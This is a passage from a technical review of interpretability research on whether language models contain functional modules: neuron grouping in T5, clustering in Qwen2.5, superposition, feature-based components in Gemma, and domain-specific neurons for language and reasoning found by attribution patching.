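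To find groups of neurons, researchers look for sets in which many pairs are active together much more often than they would be by chance. Sparse activity alone does not mean that neurons work in groups. Suppose two neurons are each active on 5 per cent of tokens. If they are active independently, they will be active together on about 0.25 per cent of tokens. If they are active together on 4 per cent, they are probably responding to the same thing.

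### Grouping neurons after training

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of grouping the neurons in a layer. One is based on co-activation, meaning how strongly neurons activate together. For each pair of neurons, they multiplied the two activations on every input where both were positive, and added up the products. They used the totals as link strengths in a graph, and divided the graph so that the strong links fell inside groups.

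The other way is to group neurons with similar input weights, because such neurons respond to similar inputs, whereas Filan and colleagues' clustering by weights groups neurons that are strongly connected to each other. Many newer models have a second set of input weights called a gate, and *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) groups neurons by those weights instead.

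Each group had 32 neurons, which gave 128 groups per layer in the 700-million-parameter T5. For each input, a small extra network predicted which groups would be most active, and the model used only the top 20 per cent. The table shows its accuracy on three tasks.

| Neurons used | Judging sentiment | Comparing two sentences | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
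| 20%, random groups | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| 20%, grouped by input weights | 95.9% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| 20%, grouped by co-activation | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |

The real groups did better than random ones, but even random groups scored 95.9, 87.3 and 80.0 per cent, close to the full model, when Zhang and colleagues chose which groups to use by their actual activations instead of a prediction. So T5 can run on a fifth of its feed-forward neurons mainly because few neurons matter for any one input. How the neurons are grouped matters less, and mostly helps the extra network predict which groups to use.

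The groups also varied in how specialised they were. The smallest T5 used some groups for more than 80 per cent of inputs and others for less than 10 per cent.

### Do the groups have functions of their own?

Several of the same researchers later tested what such groups do. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared T5 with Switch Transformer, a similar model in which every second feed-forward layer is a mixture of experts. Their Switch Transformer had 16 experts in each of these layers, so they used the earlier method to sort the neurons in each T5 layer into 16 groups. This labelled T5's neurons without changing how the model worked.

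They tested 576 narrow abilities of three kinds:

- **Word meaning:** 529 tests of telling apart two senses of the same word.
- **Facts:** 39 tests of telling true statements from false ones, each about a different type of relation.
- **Tasks:** 8 standard language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

A neuron counted as specialised in an ability if its activation alone separated the two kinds of example well enough to rank in the top 1 per cent of its layer. The best neurons in the trained models separated the examples far better than the best in untrained ones. Neurons that specialised in one ability often specialised in others of the same kind. Different kinds of ability shared fewer neurons, but the overlap was still well above the level in untrained models, especially between facts and tasks.

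Zhang and colleagues then checked whether specialised neurons were concentrated in particular groups. The table shows the share of T5's groups that contained significantly more specialised neurons than the researchers' model of chance predicted.

| Kind of ability | Untrained, random groups | Trained, random groups | Trained, real groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 1.6% | 25.2% | 33.8% |
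| Facts | 0.1% | 6.1% | 21.4% |
| Tasks | 0.1% | 0.7% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the random groups passed the test for word meaning because the test treats the 529 abilities as independent, although the same neurons are good at many of them. A random group that contains a few of those neurons therefore looks specialised. The fair comparison, between the last two columns, shows a clear concentration for facts and tasks and a weaker one for word meaning.

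Zhang and colleagues did not report results from applying the same grouping method to an untrained T5. This matters because the method groups neurons that respond to similar inputs, so neurons that are good at the same test would often end up in the same group even if the network had no larger organisation.

This problem doesn't arise with Switch Transformer, because its designers fixed the groups before training. Of its experts, 35.4 per cent specialised in word meaning, 26.0 per cent in facts and 21.9 per cent in tasks, again well above the figures for random groups. But a mixture of experts is designed to encourage specialisation, so we can learn little from this result about ordinary models like GPT-3.

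### What happened when the groups were disturbed

Zhang and colleagues tested whether T5 needs its groups by adding random noise to the groups' activations. They did this in the last four layers of the encoder (the half of T5 that reads the input), where the neurons were best at tasks, and divided each layer more finely, into 96 groups. They ranked the groups by how well their neurons predicted the answers on four tasks.

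Disturbing the top 10 per cent of groups in those layers, about 3 per cent of the total, cut average accuracy by nearly 30 per cent, to about the level of guessing. When Zhang and colleagues disturbed more than 6 per cent, disturbing whole groups hurt the model more than disturbing the same number of the best individual neurons. They conclude that the neurons in a group cooperate.

However, the damage was just as clear on five tasks that were not used to choose the groups. The experiment therefore shows that some groups matter for many tasks. It does not show that different groups do different jobs, which would require a double dissociation.

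The results for Switch Transformer were much weaker. The researchers restricted the last four layers to the experts that specialised in a task, or to an equal number of other experts, and then trained the model briefly on 128 examples. Across seven tasks, the model averaged 74.5 per cent accuracy with only the specialised experts, 72.8 per cent without them, and 73.2 per cent with no restriction. Removing the specialised experts therefore lowered average accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and on two of the tasks the model did better without them than with every expert available. The brief training may have helped the other experts compensate for their absence.

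### When do the groups settle?

Zhang and colleagues also trained their own versions of both models for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. In each copy, they ranked the groups by how good their neurons were at each ability. The correlation between rankings in successive copies reached 0.9 after about 15 per cent of training. Rankings of individual neurons did not become as stable until about 75 per cent.

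The real groups settled faster than random groups of the same size. Averaging therefore can't fully explain why they settled sooner than individual neurons, although the average of many neurons does fluctuate less than any one of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a transformer first develops a rough division of labour and then refines the role of each neuron. For T5 they used the groups found at the end of training, so the result shows when those groups acquired their roles, but not whether the model had different groups earlier.

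The grouping method works only on models with ReLU, which rules out GPT-3 in its original form. In their earlier work, Zhang and colleagues made BERT suitable for the method by replacing its activation function with ReLU and training it for another 400 steps. More than 80 per cent of inputs then activated fewer than 10 per cent of BERT's neurons. The same change might work for GPT-3, but researchers would then be studying a slightly altered model.

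### Dividing a whole model into modules

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that span all the layers of a model. They studied three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They gave the models 8,400 text samples, 1,200 in each of seven categories such as coding, mathematics and translation, and recorded each neuron's average activation on each sample. They normalised these values so that each neuron's activations had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

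Their method sorts neurons and samples into modules at the same time, without using the categories. Each neuron and each sample must belong to exactly one module. The method tries to maximise

score = average activation inside modules × balance of module sizes.

The average covers every pairing of a neuron with a sample in its own module. The balance is the harmonic mean of the number of such pairs in each module, so it drops sharply if any module is tiny. Two modules with 50 pairs each have a balance of 50, while modules with 99 pairs and 1 pair have a balance of about 2. The algorithm moves each neuron to the module that gives the best score, does the same for each sample, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

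With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, neurons were on average 0.70 standard deviations more active than usual on their own module's samples. The method scored higher than five standard clustering methods, as expected, since those methods were not designed to maximise this score. A better test was whether the modules' average activations were enough to identify a new sample's category. Guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time.

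| Number of modules | Yu and colleagues' method | Best of the five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

So the modules contain a lot of information about what kind of text the model is reading. But the other methods did almost as well with ten or more modules, even though they divided the neurons differently. This suggests that the information is spread widely enough for many different divisions to capture it.

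Yu and colleagues had a language model describe the samples that activated each module most. In one division into five modules, the samples were programming problems, creative writing, text in languages other than English, short direct queries, and instructions to play a role. Some of these are types of prompt rather than abilities. With 20 modules instead of 10, a programming module split into several more specific ones. The researchers interpret this as a hierarchy, but dividing anything into more groups tends to give narrower groups.

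### What does a clustering algorithm show?

A clustering algorithm set to return ten groups will return ten whether or not the data contain any. This can make Yu and colleagues' score misleading. A neuron's normalised activations average zero, so a neuron that averages 0.1 above zero on one half of the samples must average 0.1 below zero on the other half. If an algorithm assigns every neuron to the half on which it is more active, the average activation inside the groups will be positive even when the activations are pure noise.

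Noise can't explain their result, though, so the neurons' activity must follow some real pattern. With ten equal modules and the 7,000 samples they used to find the modules, random activations would give an average of less than 0.1, far below 0.70.

But a real pattern doesn't have to consist of separate parts. If someone sorted people by height into five groups, the groups would also differ in weight and shoe size, even though there aren't five kinds of people. Neurons could likewise vary gradually in how much they respond to code or French, and the algorithm would still divide them into groups. Yu and colleagues also allow each neuron to belong to only one module, which hides any overlap. They did this to simplify the problem, and suggest looking for a neuron's other modules afterwards.

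To show that the boundaries are real, researchers would need to find roughly the same groups with a different method and not find them in an untrained network. Yu and colleagues report neither test, and they did not disturb any module to see what it does. Their work is best seen as a map of which neurons are active on which kinds of text.

### Are neurons the right parts to group?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that networks store more features than they have neurons, which they called superposition. A feature is something the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. If they are right, many neurons help represent several unrelated features, so groups of neurons may not match the real parts of the network.

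A small example shows how two neurons can store three features.

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0 | 1 |
| Chess | 1 | 1 |

Three neurons in the next layer can recover the features, if they use ReLU:

- French = neuron 1 − neuron 2
- Cooking = neuron 2 − neuron 1
- Chess = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1

For a text about chess, the first two sums are 0 and the third is 1, which is correct. The arrangement fails only when French and cooking occur together, because a French recipe activates both neurons and the next layer then computes the same sums as for chess. If French recipes are rare, this error does little harm, and the network can represent an extra feature.

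No division of these two neurons matches the three features, because chess belongs to both groups if the neurons are separated, and a single group doesn't distinguish French from cooking. Removing neuron 1 would erase French and make chess look like cooking, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that French and chess depend on the same module.

### Do learned features form groups?

One reply to this objection is that a model's parts may be groups of features rather than groups of neurons. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for activity in the list (*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, 2025). In the example above, a successful autoencoder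 would turn the activations of the two neurons into a list of three features. However, if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and grouped those that tended to be active in the same passages of 256 tokens. When they divided the features into two broad groups, one was for code and mathematics and the other for ordinary English. When they divided them into three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

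Each feature also corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and Li and colleagues found that features in the same group tended to have similar directions. The match was far stronger than chance when they compared it with shuffled labels and with random directions. This is better evidence than a clustering result alone, because they hadn't used the directions to form the groups. But they chose the number of groups themselves and did not test how the model behaves with a group removed.

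The groups found can depend on how features are compared. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) grouped features of the smallest GPT-2 by which tokens appeared near each other when a feature was active. This produced families for punctuation, for particular languages and scripts, and for code. Grouping the same features by their directions did not recover these families. Directions may therefore reflect broad topics better than these finer types of text.

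*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest evidence that groups of features do separate jobs, because the researchers changed the groups and observed how the model responded. They also used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and gave it prompts such as a request for the capital of China. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together across the prompt, discarded features that were active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, and treated each connected set as a component.

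Some components corresponded to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as "capital of". When the researchers switched off the China component and strengthened the one for Nigeria, the model answered questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer.

| Type of question | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
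| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs, such as to the past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, changing only the most important feature worked less well, with success rates of 83, 83 and 75 per cent, so the information was spread across the group.

Deng and colleagues also checked whether switching off a component harmed performance on the other types of question. Without a translation component, the model still answered every question about countries and verbs correctly. Without a country component, it kept 100 per cent accuracy on verbs and 93 per cent on translation. Together with the changed answers, these results come close to a double dissociation between countries and translation. The components for verbs were much less separate, and switching them off reduced accuracy to between 63 and 73 per cent on all three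 types of question.

But these components are small, and a group of features for China is closer to a collection of facts about a topic than to a working part of the model. Deng and colleagues chose the relevant components by hand and tested at most eleven concepts for each type of question. They also left out the most frequently active features. Switching those off made the model's output incoherent, so the model depends on widely shared features that this method does not divide into components.

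### Neurons may be better units than expected

Recent work has weakened the case for replacing neurons with learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 makes a verb agree with its subject. When the researchers fixed all but about 200 feed-forward neurons at their average activation, the model still preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before, and when they fixed only those 200, the preference nearly disappeared. Describing the same behaviour with learned features took about as many features. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because they used the output of the whole layer, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed.

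*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many of the features transcoders learn correspond to single neurons. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, features that closely matched one neuron accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activity. Early layers had few such matches.

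They also trained transcoders more than once on the same layer. In a set of about 128,000 features, roughly 94 per cent of those that matched a neuron reappeared in another training run, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. Learned features could still pick out particular two-word phrases, which neurons almost never did, and were easier to interpret than neurons when only weakly active.

Superposition is therefore a more serious problem for groups of neurons in early layers than in late ones, where a strongly active neuron often has a fairly clear meaning. Many features depend on the training run that produced them, which is a problem for groups of features. Li and Deng's teams used autoencoders trained on the residual stream, so this result doesn't apply directly to their work. But when Deng and colleagues repeated their translation test with transcoder features, they could steer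 the model's answers only about 27 per cent of the time. Some of the groups they found may therefore depend on the tool used to extract the features as well as on the model.

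## Do different abilities use different neurons in large language models?

Different abilities mostly use different neurons, at least among the few neurons that matter most to each ability. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The neurons that mattered most for grammar and word meaning were largely different from those that mattered most for formal reasoning, reasoning about objects, or reasoning about people. This is the strongest evidence so far of functional modularity in models close to GPT-3's size. But the separation weakens quickly beyond the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, and other researchers have found that very different tasks use the same components.

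### Finding the neurons behind an answer

Han and colleagues start with minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ as little as possible but have different answers. One of their pairs is:

- original: 132 − 129 =
- alternative: 130 − 129 =

The correct answers are 3 and 1. A model that can subtract must turn the small difference between the prompts into different answers, and the aim is to find the neurons that do this.

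The obvious way is to run the original problem, give one neuron the activation it has on the alternative problem, and see how far the model's preference for 3 over 1 falls. But the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million feed-forward neurons, and each of them would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It needs one run on each version of the problem and one backward calculation, of the kind that training uses to find gradients. For each neuron,

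attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the preference for 3 over 1 would rise if the neuron's activation rose by one unit. The table uses made-up numbers to show the calculation for three neurons.

| Neuron | Original | Alternative | Difference | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
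| C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Only neuron A gets a high score. B responds strongly to the changed number but barely affects the answer. C has a large effect on the answer but is equally active in both versions, so swapping its activation would change nothing. C might, for example, help the model answer with a number rather than some other word.

The formula assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, which isn't always true. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, a small change to one makes no difference, so its gradient is close to zero and the method can miss both. Han and colleagues therefore checked their results by actually swapping activations.

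A more serious limitation is that the method misses neurons like C. Comparing a minimal pair identifies the neurons that decide between the two answers, but not the neurons that both versions of the problem need. Han and colleagues also calculated attributions only at the last token before the answer, which excludes neurons that act only on earlier tokens. For both reasons, the results could leave out many of the neurons a model uses to read a question.

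### The tasks and the models

Han and colleagues built or adapted 46 tasks in four domains:

- **Language (8 tasks):** for example, choosing the right verb form, or giving the plural of a made-up word.
- **Formal reasoning (20 tasks):** arithmetic in digits and in words, logic, sorting numbers, and predicting what a short computer program will output.
- **Physical reasoning (9 tasks):** for example, whether an object will float or sink, or bounce or break.
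- **Social reasoning (9 tasks):** inferring people's emotions, beliefs and goals, and judging whether an action is moral or appropriate.

The four domains come from neuroscience, where brain imaging has linked each to its own network of regions. The six models were Mistral's 24- and 123-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in two sizes, OLMo 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. All were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow instructions.

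For each task, the researchers added up every neuron's attributions over all the problems and kept the top 0.1 per cent. This gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. They then compared the sets for each pair of tasks:

overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

### What the tasks had in common

Tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average, which means that about 23 per cent of one task's neurons were also in the other task's set. Tasks in different domains overlapped by 3.0 per cent on average, or about 6 per cent of one task's neurons. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.1 per cent of their neurons, so even tasks as different as grammar and arithmetic tend to share more neurons than they would by chance.

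Han and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect the model's answers by selecting neurons using one task and disturbing them during another. For example, they might select the neurons for adding two numbers, then have the model solve an equation with those neurons set to the values they would have had on a different equation. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

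| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

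Language was by far the most separate domain. Disturbing its neurons hardly affected reasoning, and disturbing the reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Most earlier work on groups of neurons had not shown this kind of double dissociation. The evidence was weakest for social reasoning, where the ablation results were not statistically significant on their own.

The overall averages make the effect look somewhat larger than it is in a typical domain. Formal reasoning has the largest effects, and it accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs because it has 20 of the 46 tasks. If each domain counted equally, the loss within domains would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. The difference between domains would still be large, and it appeared in all six models.

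The researchers also asked the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 an open-ended question about a rubber band left in a hot car. When they set its language neurons to zero, the model described the physics correctly but made grammatical mistakes. When they instead set its physical reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. This is only one example, and they set the top 5 per cent of neurons to zero instead of the top 0.1 per cent.

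Neurons for all four domains were most common in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons were also common in the early ones, so the groups are not in separate parts of the network. Han and colleagues did not examine whether neurons in the same domain are more strongly connected to each other than to other neurons. Their results are therefore evidence of functional but not structural modularity.

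### How far does the separation go?

The separation depends heavily on how many neurons are counted as important. The next table shows the same analysis with smaller and larger sets of neurons. The accuracy figures are for Qwen2.5-32B only.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
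| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

With the top 5 per cent of neurons, tasks in different domains overlapped almost as much as tasks in the same domain. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance alone would produce an overlap of only about 2.6 per cent at this size. So each domain seems to have a small set of specialised neurons, along with many others that contribute less and are shared by several domains.

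The size of the damage also depends on how the researchers disturbed the neurons. Giving a neuron its value from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with two neutral methods, fixing each neuron at its average activation and setting it to zero. The table shows the accuracy lost on tasks in the same domain.

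| Domain | Value from the alternative problem | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

The neutral methods did less than 1 point of damage to other domains, so the pattern is the same. But without its top neurons for physical reasoning, the model still solved nearly all the physical problems it could solve before, so these neurons contribute to its answers but usually aren't necessary. A brain injury that removes a whole language area does much more harm, so the comparison with brain damage is loose.

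### Could the tasks themselves produce the groups?

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings, so neurons that merely respond to those subjects might produce the same groups.

Han and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompts could identify the four domains as well as the neuron overlaps could. They ran a clustering algorithm on the neuron overlaps and on four measures of similarity between the prompts, then compared the resulting groups with the domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The neuron overlaps scored 0.78, while the four measures of prompt similarity scored between 0.04 and 0.39. The researchers told the algorithm to find four groups, so this doesn't show that four is the natural number of groups,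 but the neuron overlaps clearly matched the domains better than the wording did.

Similarity in the prompts' meaning may still explain part of the overlap. In a further analysis, tasks in the same domain shared more neurons even after controlling for how similar their prompts were. But when similarity was measured with SBERT, a model designed to compare the meanings of sentences, this effect was only about a third as large as with the three simpler measures.

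The physical tasks may also share neurons because their prompts have similar layouts. In seven of the nine, the model sees two examples with labels, such as "floats" and "sinks", and then has to label a third. Some of the shared neurons could be involved in choosing between two labels, whatever the labels mean. Three of the social tasks have a similar layout, so comparing them with the physical tasks would show how much the layout contributes to the overlap.

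A smaller study, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), separates the effects of wording and ability more clearly. It tested five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters on the same sums in digits and in words. It also tested them on writing out an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 in words without calculating it. The circuits for calculating in digits and in words were fairly similar, but the circuits for calculating an expression and for writing out the same expression were less alike. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on the words or symbols in the prompt.

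As another check, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The analysis separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. If vocabulary were enough to produce the reasoning groups, they should have appeared in GPT-2 too, because it can represent the difference between words about people and words about objects.

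However, this is weak evidence about how GPT-2 is organised. GPT-2 answered both versions of a problem correctly in 77 per cent of the language pairs, but in only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs, where guessing would give 25 per cent. In the reasoning pairs, it usually gave the same answer to both versions. The method detects neurons that switch a model from one answer to the other, so it can't find much when the model rarely switches.

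Han and colleagues also describe the effect in GPT-2 as ten times weaker than in any large model, but their figures don't support this. On a standard measure of effect size, GPT-2 scored 0.37 and the lowest-scoring large model scored 0.68.

### Are these the right domains?

Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner. They assigned those tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists believe each brain network does. The clustering supports these assignments, since it mostly recovered the domains without using the labels.

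Physical reasoning is the most debatable case. Han and colleagues treat it as a domain with its own brain network. But Mahowald and colleagues say that it, like logic, mathematics and computer code, engages the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions active in many difficult tasks. Physical reasoning also overlapped most with other domains in the language models. The models may separate physical reasoning from formal reasoning more clearly than the brain does, or the tasks may differ in other ways, such as layout.

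The selection of problems may also have made the domains look more distinct. Han and colleagues included a task for a model only if the model got both versions right at least 60 per cent of the time, and they discarded the pairs it failed. This was necessary because there is little point in looking for the source of an ability that a model lacks, but it means the results cover only problems the models solved.

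They did not analyse attention heads. A model could have specialised neurons but use the same heads for many abilities, and studies of attention heads suggest that this happens.

### Is learning the tasks enough?

Some neuroscientists think the brain has specialised regions partly because using only a few neurons for each task saves energy. Using fewer neurons doesn't save energy in a language model. Han and colleagues therefore argue that specialisation in these models must have another cause, and suggest that the need to avoid interference between tasks may be enough by itself to produce modules.

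Weight decay complicates this argument, because a model trained with it doesn't learn from task performance alone. Ai2's recipe for OLMo 2 includes a weight decay of 0.1, and Meta trained Llama 3 with AdamW, a version of Adam with decoupled weight decay. Mistral's blog posts introducing its two models don't give such details, but weight decay is so common that all six models probably had it.

The argument about energy still holds, because weight decay shrinks connections and doesn't penalise a neuron for being active. But testing the wider claim, that learning the tasks is enough, would require comparing models trained with and without decay. The small networks that learned 20 tasks give the claim some support, since the strength of their weight penalty had little effect on how many groups they formed. Nobody appears to have made the comparison in large language models.

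This gap matters less for GPT-3, because OpenAI trained it with weight decay too. If decay helped produce the specialised neurons in the later models, it could have done the same in GPT-3, although GPT-3's decay was weak.

### Earlier searches for language and reasoning units

Earlier studies found good evidence of specialisation for language but much less for reasoning. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a neuroscience test that locates the brain's language areas by comparing activity during real sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. They gave language models 240 examples of each and selected the 1 per cent of units whose activity differed most. These units were numbers in the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons.

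Removing the language units badly damaged language in all ten models tested, including two large versions of GPT-2, while removing random units did little. Without its language units, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". Comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic revealed specialised reasoning units in only three of ten models. Comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs revealed specialised social reasoning units in four.

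The two studies used such different methods that their results on reasoning don't necessarily conflict. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters and used only one benchmark for each kind of reasoning. Comparing hard problems with easy ones may also pick out units that respond to difficulty instead of units that do the calculation.

The results for language are harder to reconcile. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that a model without its language units can't do any task given to it in words, but Han and colleagues found that disturbing the language neurons barely affected reasoning. This is probably because comparing sentences with nonsense, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, finds units involved in reading any text, while Han and colleagues' minimal pairs find neurons that choose between "is" and "are". Han and colleagues' language neurons are therefore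 not a complete language system, and their reasoning tasks probably depend on shared reading units that minimal pairs don't identify.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) raises a serious objection to the ablation results. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a method that looks for large differences in activity will tend to select them. Setting such units to zero can badly impair a model, whatever they normally do. But AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the units they selected responded more strongly to ordinary sentences than to equations or code, which large activations alone would not obviously explain.

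### Is language a single module?

Even within language, different skills use partly different components. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven models, including GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, for units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They tested 67 points of English grammar.

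For each point of grammar, the researchers split the sentences in half and found the top 1 per cent of units separately for each half. The two sets shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units. When they labelled grammatical sentences at random as "ungrammatical", the overlap was only about 1 per cent, so units with unusually large activations can't explain the result.

Different kinds of agreement also shared units. Subject–verb agreement ("the keys are"), agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these", and agreement between a pronoun and the noun it refers to had 15 to 23 per cent of their units in common. They shared only 6 to 8 per cent with other parts of grammar. Rules about quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", shared hardly any units even with each other. No unit in any model was important for all 67 points.

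Removing the relevant units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from less than 1 point in a DeepSeek model to 21 in a Gemma model, and was about 4 in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 therefore has units that consistently respond to particular points of grammar, but it doesn't depend on them very strongly.

Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits and found little sign of a single language module. They tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five formal tasks, such as grammar and word meaning, and five functional ones, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of objects in boxes. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that could reproduce at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

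The circuits for two formal tasks typically overlapped by 15 per cent, only slightly more than the 11 per cent for a formal and a functional task. The circuits for simple arithmetic and for judging which year is later also overlapped little, although Han and colleagues would count both tasks as formal reasoning.

The division was clearer when Hanna and colleagues tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. They scored the circuit's performance on the other task from 0 (no ability) to 1 (the full model's performance).

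| Circuit and new task | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

All these scores are low, but clustering them put the formal tasks in a group of their own. The same happened when the researchers looked for circuits made of neurons instead of connections. Two circuits that share few parts may still be able to do some of each other's work if the shared parts are the most important ones. Kisako and colleagues similarly warn that low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that two abilities are independent.

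Hanna and colleagues also found that every circuit used all of the model's feed-forward layers. This is compatible with Han and colleagues' results, because different tasks can use different neurons within the same layer. But it rules out whole layers being dedicated to particular abilities.

### When different tasks use the same parts

Some tasks that seem unrelated use largely the same circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model has to complete text such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one.

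The tasks have different subjects and sentence structures, but GPT-2 uses a similar procedure for both. Some attention heads detect that a word appears twice, others use this to determine which word to copy, and a third group copies it. The two tasks share 25 of their 32 most important heads.

Merullo and colleagues then used what they knew about the task with names to improve GPT-2 Medium's performance on the task with colours. The model gave the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time, partly because some heads that help with names were sending an unclear signal. When the researchers made four of these heads behave as they do in the task with names, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This is strong evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism, since overlap alone would not have predicted which heads to adjust.

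So a model's parts may correspond to general operations, such as finding a repeated word or copying, rather than to abilities that people would recognise. In the small networks trained on 20 tasks, neurons also formed groups by operation. Different abilities don't always reuse the same parts, though. Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit for judging which year is later has essentially nothing in common with the one for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews several such studies and concludes that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

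Models can also fail to reuse their parts when reusing them would help. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same addition and subtraction problems in digits and in three languages. They used attribution patching to find the top 1 per cent of feed-forward neurons for each format.

| Format | Typical accuracy | Overlap with the neurons for digits |
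|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 6.9% |

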